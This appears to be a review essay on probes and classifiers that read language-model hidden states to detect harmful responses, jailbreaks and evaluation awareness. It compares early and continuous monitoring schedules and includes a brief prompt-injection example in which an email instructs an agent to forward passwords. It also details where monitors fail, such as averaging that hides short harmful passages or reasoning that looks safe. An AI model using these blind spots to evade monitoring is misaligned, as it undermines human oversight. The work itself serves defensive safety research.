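*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) points out that, with random sampling, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another. Suppose a model answers one prompt ten times and three of the answers are harmful. All ten runs have the same hidden states before sampling starts, so a monitor that reads the last prompt token gives them all the same score. It can flag all ten and raise seven false alarms, or flag none and miss the three harmful answers. Its AUROC within this prompt is 0.5, because every comparison between a harmful and a safe answer is a tie.

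A better probe can't remove this limit. The most informative score a prompt can have is its true rate of harmful answers, which is 30% here. Suppose the model also answers a second prompt ten times, always safely, and the monitor correctly ranks the first prompt as riskier. There are 3 × 17 = 51 ways to pair a harmful answer with a safe one. The monitor ranks 30 of these pairs correctly and ties on the other 21, so

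$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{30 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 21}{51} \approx 0.79.$$

Knowing that a prompt carries a 30% risk is still useful, for example to decide which responses need closer checking. The limit doesn't apply under greedy decoding or to prompt labels.

But a prompt label is a poor substitute for a label of the whole interaction if the aim is to stop harmful responses. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares three sets of prompt labels with interaction labels on 1,050 audited pairs of prompts and responses. The prompt labels matched the interaction labels only 57–63% of the time. Most of the disagreements were safe responses to malicious prompts, and different models failed on different prompts.

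Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows how much a probe can gain from reading the start of a response. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token, to sample several answers to each of a set of logic questions, then paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question. A probe that reads only the prompt must give both answers in a pair the same score. A probe on the hidden states up to the 48th generated token, before the model had stated an answer, scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs.

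The extra information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word counts got 75% of the same pairs right from the same tokens. Both may have been detecting how soon the model gave its answer, since the wrong answer usually came sooner. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came before the right one, but only 52% otherwise. On grade-school maths problems, it got 53% of pairs right, which is consistent with guessing.

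### ForeSight: a reading one token later

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states of the first generated token itself to predict whether the response will be harmful. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore get different scores if their first tokens differ.

To get training labels, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B write full responses to prompts from five safety benchmarks. Three other language models judged each response, and the researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed. ForeSight then works in four steps:

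1. **Sparse selection.** At each layer, ForeSight fits a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. The importance of dimension $j$ is the gap between its weights for the two classes, $a_j = |W_{\text{harmful},j} - W_{\text{safe},j}|$. ForeSight keeps the most important dimensions until they make up 35% of the total. If the importances were 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, it would keep two dimensions, because the first alone accounts for only 30%.
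2. **Clustering.** Many of the remaining dimensions rise and fall together across prompts. ForeSight groups similar ones with a standard algorithm called k-means and replaces each group with its average.
3. **Layer weighting.** ForeSight multiplies each layer's averages by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how well that layer's classifier did on validation data. The worst layer gets 0 and the best gets 1.
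4. **Classification.** A small neural network takes the weighted averages from all layers and outputs a probability of harm. ForeSight flags the response if the probability is at least 50%.

On a third model, Mistral-7B, the first two steps reduced 131,072 numbers to 49,799 and then to 640. Performance improved at each step, with the F1 score rising from 80.0 to 86.7 and then to 88.3. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, and for a single class it is

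$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly identified cases}}{2 \times \text{correctly identified cases} + \text{misses} + \text{false alarms}}.$$

Wang, Wei and colleagues compared ForeSight with nine other methods on the five benchmarks.

| F1 (%) | Llama: ForeSight | Llama: best rival | Qwen: ForeSight | Qwen: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 70.0 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
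| CatQA | 63.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 56.0 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 74.1 | 81.5 | 62.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 69.1 |

The comparison appears to mix two versions of F1. ForeSight's scores match its published accuracies if F1 is the average over the harmful and safe classes. Those of one rival, Latent Guard, match only if F1 covers the harmful class alone, which usually gives a lower number when harm is rare. On HarmEval with Qwen, the figures fit a test set of 94 responses, one of them harmful, which ForeSight caught with one false alarm and Latent Guard caught with two. Their published scores are 83.1 and 50.0. If both used the average, Latent Guard would score about 74 on HarmEval and slightly beat ForeSight on WildJailbreak with Qwen (73.5 against 72.5). The mix-up helps Latent Guard in other cases, including CatQA with Llama, the only benchmark on which ForeSight appears to lose.

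The general-purpose models in the comparison may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper describes them as receiving the request and the first ten tokens of the response. But its printed instructions tell them they are reading only the start of the response, without the request, and should prefer "safe" if the text is too short to judge.

ForeSight did worse on prompts from an unfamiliar source. When the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 ranged from 41.85 to 72.15. It still beat the three other trained detectors in every comparison, though the scoring problem may affect these results too. Its false alarms included safe responses to alarming prompts, so it was partly detecting the topic of the request.

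### Does the first token hold the most information?

Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on the first generated token and applied it unchanged elsewhere in the response. Its accuracy held up fairly well at later tokens on Llama but declined on Qwen. Accuracy was also lower at the last prompt token, which the researchers take as evidence that the first generated token adds information.

But the classifier was transferred, so its lower accuracy at other positions may only reflect a mismatch. The comparison also used HarmEval, where the judges agreed that only nine of Qwen's responses were harmful.

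The choice of first token can itself affect whether a response is harmful. In a small trial, the researchers took 25 prompts to which Llama had given harmful responses and resampled the first token when ForeSight's score was high. They found a low-risk first token for 21 prompts, and 17 of the new responses were safe. They don't report how many would have been safe if they had resampled without ForeSight. Since the original responses were all harmful, some would probably have improved by chance.

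They also kept the first token fixed and pushed its hidden state away from the harmful direction. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.3% to 70.0%, while a push in a random direction lowered it to 74.4%. This is weak evidence that the model uses the signal ForeSight detects.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

A high score before the response begins could mean that the model has detected a harmful request, or that it is about to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that these two signals appear at different token positions. They read the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last prompt token. Only the template tokens that end the user's turn and open the model's lie between these positions.

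The most informative cases are those where the model responds wrongly. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states of harmful requests that the model went on to answer were close to those of other harmful requests. At the last prompt token, they were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The hidden states therefore went from grouping by whether the request was harmful to grouping by whether the model would refuse it, within a few tokens and before the model had written anything.

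The researchers also tested the two signals by changing the model's hidden states. They gave the model a harmless instruction, asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

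This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that a push towards refusal leaves the judgement of harm intact, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. As Zhao, Huang and colleagues explained to a reader, their "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No", and the refusal direction may mainly promote such words. So the push could have made "No" more likely whatever the model's judgement was.

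Zhao, Huang and colleagues built Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal. It compares a hidden state with the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and flags the request if the state is closer to the harmful average. On harmful requests to Qwen2 that used persuasion, they report 75% accuracy for Latent Guard, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The signal changed little when they trained models to comply with harmful requests. If that holds generally, a monitor could catch harmful requests that the model no longer refuses.

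### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested that idea on 15 open models with 38 ways of reading their hidden states. The test prompts were existing requests with misleading wording. The harmful requests used slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks, and the harmless ones used violent-sounding words or the same kinds of jailbreak.

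Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, so the researchers used the model's refusals as a benchmark. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts each monitor caught. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones.

| Median over 15 models | Harmful prompts caught |
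|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 32% |
| Classifier on a separate model's sentence embeddings | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, last prompt token | 44% |

(The linear probe and the embedding classifier each had 2,000 training examples per class.)

At the end of the instruction, the monitors did no better than waiting to see whether the model refused. A small neural network at that position caught 36%, but it did clearly better than refusals in only two models and clearly worse in two others. All the hidden-state monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on held-out prompts like those in the training data, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

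Latent Guard did better at the last prompt token, with a median gain of about 7 percentage points over each model's own refusals. To find out whether it was detecting harm or the coming refusal, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's monitor predicts A's refusals on the prompts where A and B disagree. They calculated

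$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose the two monitors agree on every prompt's score, which depends only on the request. On these prompts, model A refuses exactly the ones model B answers, so if the score predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7, it predicts B's with 0.3, and the result is zero. A positive result means each monitor follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of prompts, the median result was 0.04 for Latent Guard at the end of the instruction, 0.23 for Latent Guard at the last prompt token, and 0.45 for the probability that the model's first word would open a refusal.

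This supports the separation that Zhao, Huang and colleagues described, but it weakens the case for using either position as an independent check. The earlier reading is mostly independent of the model's decision but catches no more harm than the refusals do. The later one catches more, largely by detecting hesitation that the model's final response doesn't fully show. When a linear probe at the later position was trained on more examples of harm, its gain over the refusals fell from 8.2 percentage points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, whereas a better measure of harm should have improved with more data.

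One harmless prompt was a request for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it only at the end of the instruction. Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard wrongly flagged it only at the last prompt token, the same error the model made.

The gain at the last prompt token also depends on what counts as a refusal. Mishra and colleagues searched each response for stock refusal phrases, so they counted refusals worded differently as answers. In an audit of 135 responses counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Some of the monitor's extra catches were therefore requests that the model had already handled safely. Counting those responses as refusals would raise the models' own catch rate and make the end-of-instruction monitors look worse.

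Hidden states did have an advantage on persuasive prompts. The models refused only about 5% of harmful requests that came with a persuasive argument, and most monitors caught more. With 2,000 training examples per class, in all 15 models, a linear probe at the end of the instruction ranked these requests better than the embedding classifier did. More generally, *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that probes at the final prompt token miss many disguised harmful requests.

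### Recognising a test before reasoning begins

The best position may differ for other kinds of assessment. In the evaluation-awareness experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, a section sign in the response marked that the model had recognised a test. The strongest readings came from the tokens that open the model's turn, just before its reasoning. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 there across four benchmarks. A different method, which translates hidden states into words the model might say later, reached 0.717.

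| AUROC of the best probe | Just before reasoning | Start of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.929 |
| EvalAwareBench (prompts with test-like cues) | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers (hypothetical scenarios) | 0.527 | 0.578 |

BBH is the clearest exception, but it provides little evidence about evaluation awareness in general. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Another probe also showed the opposite pattern on BBH, falling from 0.931 just before the reasoning to 0.427 at its start. The small rise on Triggers is within the margin of error.

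When Donnelly and colleagues sampled several responses to the same prompt, the section sign appeared at stable rates, so the prompt largely determined whether the model would use it. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain why the early readings were so poor. A better probe on the same early states could do much better, before the model writes anything.

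## Monitors that read throughout generation

A reading at the last prompt token, or one token later as in ForeSight, can't reflect any text that comes after it, including tokens the model generates later. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a browser or an email account, also takes in text that neither the user nor the model wrote. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and one email contains instructions to forward the owner's passwords. An early monitor would be correct to let the request through, because the harmful instructions only enter the conversation when the agent reads that email.

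Even greedy decoding doesn't completely fix the response in advance. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested three models while varying the numerical precision and the number of requests processed together. At the prompt, the resulting rounding differences changed fewer than one in a thousand probe verdicts. During generation, they sometimes changed which token was most likely, which made the text diverge. Almost all changes in the probe's verdict during generation occurred in responses that had diverged.

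### A probe at every token of the reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tracked a probe's predictions through the reasoning of seven models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B, four sizes of Qwen3 and two of Gemma 4. The probe reads the prompt and the reasoning and predicts whether the final response will be harmful. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, labeled the responses. At each token, small neural networks compress the hidden states from 12 to 14 layers, and a final step combines their outputs into one probability.

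The researchers compared a reading at the last token alone with average and maximum pooling over all tokens. They also varied the training data. The table gives the mean AUROC (%) over the seven models.

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset conversations inside a fixed template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Dataset responses inside a fixed template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
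| Dataset text in the model's usual chat format | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its response | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| All four | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Pooling scored higher in every row, but the overall gap of 20.5 points overstates the disadvantage of using a single state. In the first two rows, the last-token probe was trained at the end of the template's closing phrase, "The above content is", and then applied at the end of the model's reasoning. The mismatch between these positions may explain much of the transferred probe's poor score. With training on the model's own reasoning, the gap between the last token and the maximum shrinks to 10.5 points.

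Single-token readings were also unstable. The probability moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a monitor that acted on each reading separately would keep changing its classification.

The pooled probes also did better than language models that judged the written reasoning, and the best of these judges averaged 82.2%. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the judges saw only the reasoning, while the probes also read the user's request. The judges also had instructions to answer in one word. AUROC depends on how well the answers rank the examples, and one-word answers rank them less finely than graded scores do.

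### How a running maximum keeps an early warning

To get a pooled score at every token, Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a cumulative maximum. If $\phi(h_i)$ is the compressed hidden state at token $i$ in one layer, the score at token $t$ is

$$u_t = \max_{i \le t} \phi(h_i), \qquad s_t = w \cdot u_t + b.$$

The maximum applies to each number in the compressed state separately. In an invented example, that state has two numbers, one for signs of harm and one for signs of safety. The probe gives them weights of 2 and −1, and $b$ is zero.

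| Token | Harm | Safety | Score from this token | Score from running maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

At token 2 the current state no longer shows the warning, but the pooled score still includes it. At token 3 the pooled score falls because new evidence of safety has appeared. If the monitor instead used the highest score so far, its score would stay at 5 whatever came next. A running maximum could also keep the high refusal scores that Yin and colleagues measured before the drop at the end of reasoning.

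The monitor's pooled score includes information from earlier tokens, so a high score at token 500 doesn't show that the model's internal state at that token still carries the assessment.

Much of the signal is available early. The researchers trained a second classifier on the shape of the score's curve, using features such as its trend and last value. Its mean AUROC was 88.8% with the prompt and the first 50 tokens of reasoning, 93.8% with 500 tokens, and 94.4% with up to 4,000. (The median length of reasoning in the harm tests was 592 tokens.) Reading up to 4,000 tokens instead of 50 halved the share of pairs that the classifier ranked wrongly, from 11.2% to 5.6%.

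The shape of the curve helped most where the basic probe was poor. On average, it added 21.7 points in the 34 comparisons where the basic probe scored below 70%, and nothing where the probe scored 80% or more. Some of that gain comes from correcting a reversed score. On one unfamiliar dataset, the basic probe for Gemma 4 12B had an AUROC of 30.7%. Changing the sign alone would raise that to 69.3%, while the second classifier reached 80.2%.

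Neither method did well when the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. On 508 such cases, with thresholds that flagged 5% of safe responses, the basic probe caught 38.4% and the second classifier 42.1%, a difference small enough to be noise. In one case, a user asked for prank call ideas, and the model's reasoning repeatedly aimed for harmless ones. The response then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker, which WildGuard labelled harmful. That label is debatable, but the case shows a limit of this monitor, which stops reading at the end of the reasoning, before the model writes the response.

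### False alarms over a long response

Reading every token gives a monitor many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless tokens, a response has 2,000 tokens, and the errors are independent. If one flag is enough to stop the response, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 18\%.$$

To keep false alarms down to one response in 2,000, the monitor could afford only about one error in four million tokens.

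Requiring two flagged tokens instead of one cuts the 18% false-alarm rate to about 1.8%. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) offers this option in a system that builds short yes-or-no rules from interpretable features of Gemma-2-9B. Each input to a rule records whether a feature fired at the last token, at any token so far, or at least twice. Across 24 tasks, 61% of the selected inputs covered the whole text instead of its last token. The system ran 1,000 rules at once while keeping 97–98% of the model's normal throughput, so false alarms are a bigger obstacle than the slowdown from monitoring.

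Smoothing the scores is another remedy. Suppose harmless tokens have scores with a mean of 0 and independent normal noise of size 1. A threshold of 3.7 then flags about 0.01% of these tokens. Averaging the last 16 scores reduces the noise to 0.25, so a threshold of 0.93 flags the same share. A steady harmful signal of size 2 is now easy to detect, though the average takes about eight tokens to pass the threshold. A single token with a score of 10 adds only 0.63 to the average, so the smoothed monitor would usually miss it.

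Real errors aren't independent. If the same 0.01% of flagged tokens came in runs of 20, only about 1% of the responses would contain a run. But requiring two flags would barely help, and a 16-token average wouldn't remove the runs. Such runs are likely when the topic itself sets off the probe. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that put so much weight on specialist terms that they flagged harmless text containing them. Smoothing does little for this kind of error, which better training examples can address.

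### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered the length problem with real prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used short prompts to train the probes and set the thresholds, but the tests included prompts padded with code, and the harmless ones among these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

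| How the monitor combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Harmful long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average of all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single token for each of 20 patterns | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
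| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging a monitor's scores over the whole prompt hides a short harmful passage, while taking the maximum keeps the passage but also keeps the worst error in 900,000 tokens. If errors in different stretches were independent, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate on 10,000 tokens would falsely flag about 60% of prompts 90 times as long. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further tests, which takes the highest average over any ten-token window.

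The selected probe still flagged 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. To improve accuracy, the researchers combined it with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies the uncertain ones. With about 8% of prompts sent to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

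These findings informed the probes that Google deployed with Gemini. However, the probes in these experiments read only the user's side of the conversation, and Kramár and colleagues say they did not investigate flagging a response partway through. Their results are therefore evidence about pooling over long texts, not about monitoring a response as the model writes it.

### Anthropic's classifiers for Claude

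*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that monitors each response throughout generation. A linear probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

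Training such a probe raises a problem, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges share their first 100 tokens, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% on all 100 shared tokens, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, then weight each position's error by

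$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. A position that scores −5 gets about a three-thousandth of the weight of one that scores 3. The probe can therefore keep its score low through a harmless opening without a penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a lot. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window, because it needs only one stored number:

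$$m_t = \gamma z_t + (1-\gamma)\,m_{t-1}.$$

A probe trained this way doesn't depend on the model's first assessment lasting, because at token 500 it is meant to detect harm in the exchange so far.

This monitoring takes little computation. A probe on every layer needs a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Most of the added computation therefore happens in the second stage, which handled about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial on real conversations. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7%.

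The new system flagged 0.05% of queries in the trial. This approximates the false-alarm rate because nearly all traffic is harmless, though some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. If the second stage made every final decision to flag, it cleared about 99% of the queries the probe sent it.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, which represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% for a version of the older design, and gives 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. The system with the probe used about an eighth of the compute of that two-stage system, but the probe did not reduce the share of queries flagged.

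Their tests also give some support for classifying the prompt and response together. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 against a single classifier that read both. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### AERIC: the prompt and the current state together

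*AERIC* (2026) explicitly combines an early reading with a continuous one. Before the response begins, the software stores a summary $p$ of the prompt's hidden states. At each later token, three linear probes produce scores:

- **Hazard**, $f_t$: whether harmful text is likely to begin within a short distance. It uses the current hidden state.
- **Support**, $c_t$: whether the response looks safe, supportive or calming. It also uses the current state.
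- **Drift**, $r_t$: whether the difference $h_t - p$ looks more like an unsafe response than a safe one. Its training data pairs safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

The monitor combines them as $g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$ and smooths the result with a moving average that gives the newest token a weight of 0.3. The three probes have only 387 trained parameters in total.

On Qwen3-8B, AERIC reached an AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which the danger depends on context, and 0.858 on a set of harmful advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model that checks text as it appears, scored 0.683 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap on both sets. With hazard and support alone, AERIC scored 0.699 and 0.843, so the comparison with the stored summary of the prompt added about 0.015 on each set. The small gain may mean that the current state already contains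 most of the information in the summary, since attention can bring it forward from the prompt.

AERIC's other tests measured how early it raises an alarm. The threshold allowed false alarms on at most 10% of safe responses in a separate calibration set.

| Harmful requests flagged by AERIC | Within 8 tokens | Within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 64.4% |
| HarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 34.4% | 46.6% |
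| SocialHarmBench, Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma 4 E4B | 67.6% | 73.6% |

Most of the alarms came in the first eight tokens, which suggests that the monitor was largely detecting the request. The test counts an alarm as a success even if the model was about to refuse. Qwen3Guard flagged only 10.6% of the HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B within 64 tokens, but it used its own threshold, and a guard that judges responses should not flag a refusal. A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high to block responses automatically.

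AERIC's clearest advantage is speed. It added 2.3% to the time needed to generate 64 tokens, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard. The paper presents AERIC as a warning system and leaves open what a service should do when AERIC raises a warning.

### Speculative Probing: reusing the draft layer

Many recent models come with a small extra layer for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. The layer drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The draft layer keeps its own KV cache for the whole text, and *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) uses that cache for monitoring. It appends a learned vector to the end of the text, runs the draft layer on it once, and applies a linear probe to the result. The new position can attend to every earlier one, and the vector determines what information it retrieves, while the layer's weights stay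 fixed. A temporary buffer holds the extra position, so normal drafting is unchanged.

They tested the method on four tasks. They compared it with a small neural network applied to the last token and with MultiMax, a probe from Google's experiments that keeps the highest-scoring token for each of several patterns. The accuracies (%) below are for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Task | Last token | MultiMax | Speculative Probing, one step |
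|---|---|---|---|
| User contradicts the system prompt | 81.7 | 93.5 | 91.3 |
| Reasoning repeats itself | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| Reasoning explores several hypotheses | 74.5 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Prompt is unsafe | 75.0 | 77.8 | 76.2 |

Across four models and four tasks, the one-step version beat MultiMax in six of the 16 comparisons. Choosing the best of one, two or five steps raised that to eight. The test sets had 200 to 500 examples, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The gap was larger when probes for Qwen3.5-9B were trained on one set of unsafe prompts and tested on another, with two-step Speculative Probing scoring 79% and MultiMax 69%.

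The amount of computation Speculative Probing needs depends on how often it reads the text. For a text of $n$ tokens, one reading takes on the order of $d^2 + nd$ operations, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. MultiMax takes $n \times d \times 100$ for the whole text. With 2,000 tokens and $d = 4{,}096$, one reading takes about 25 million operations, and MultiMax takes about 819 million. But MultiMax can process each token once and keep running maxima, whereas Speculative Probing has to attend to all the text so far at every reading. Reading at every token would take about 42 billion operations, some 50 times as many as MultiMax, while reading every 100 tokens would take about half as many as MultiMax. These formulas ignore constant factors, but they suggest that Speculative Probing suits occasional checks better than continuous ones.

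### One early reading, continuous reading, or both

| Schedule | Added cost | Delay before a warning | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before the response | One small probe per response | None, so the software can block the response before any text appears | Whatever the prompt determines |
| At every token | One small probe per token, with added time of about 2% in AERIC's test | Some harmful text may appear first, and smoothing adds several tokens | Also sampled text, reasoning and tool results |
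| Both | Slightly more than continuous reading | None for prompts that are clearly harmful | The widest, but false alarms from both readings add up |

None of these experiments compares all three schedules on the same model at the same total false-alarm rate. The closest evidence, Chrabąszcz and colleagues' 50-token result and AERIC's result from the first eight tokens, suggests that an early reading provides most of the benefit for ordinary harmful requests. Neither test included tool results, where an early reading is least likely to work.

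A service can reduce the delay by holding back the latest few tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a 16-token buffer delays the text by about a third of a second.

A monitor should use the late evidence to update the risk estimated from the prompt, rather than raise an alarm whenever either reading is high. Suppose late evidence is 20 times as likely in a harmful response as in a safe one. If the prompt carried a 30% risk, the evidence raises it to about 90%. If the prompt carried a 0.1% risk, the evidence raises it to only about 2%, which might justify a closer check but not a block. This calculation assumes the late evidence is independent of what the early reading detected. If a probe reacts to the topic at both points, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

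For an agent, a monitor can also take more than one reading without taking thousands. Each tool result is new input that the model processes before it writes again, so the monitor can take a reading at the end of each result. With 20 tool results and a 0.01% error rate per reading, about 0.2% of harmless tasks would set off a false alarm. In the inbox example, this monitor could first detect the planted instructions right after the email arrived, before the agent acted on them.
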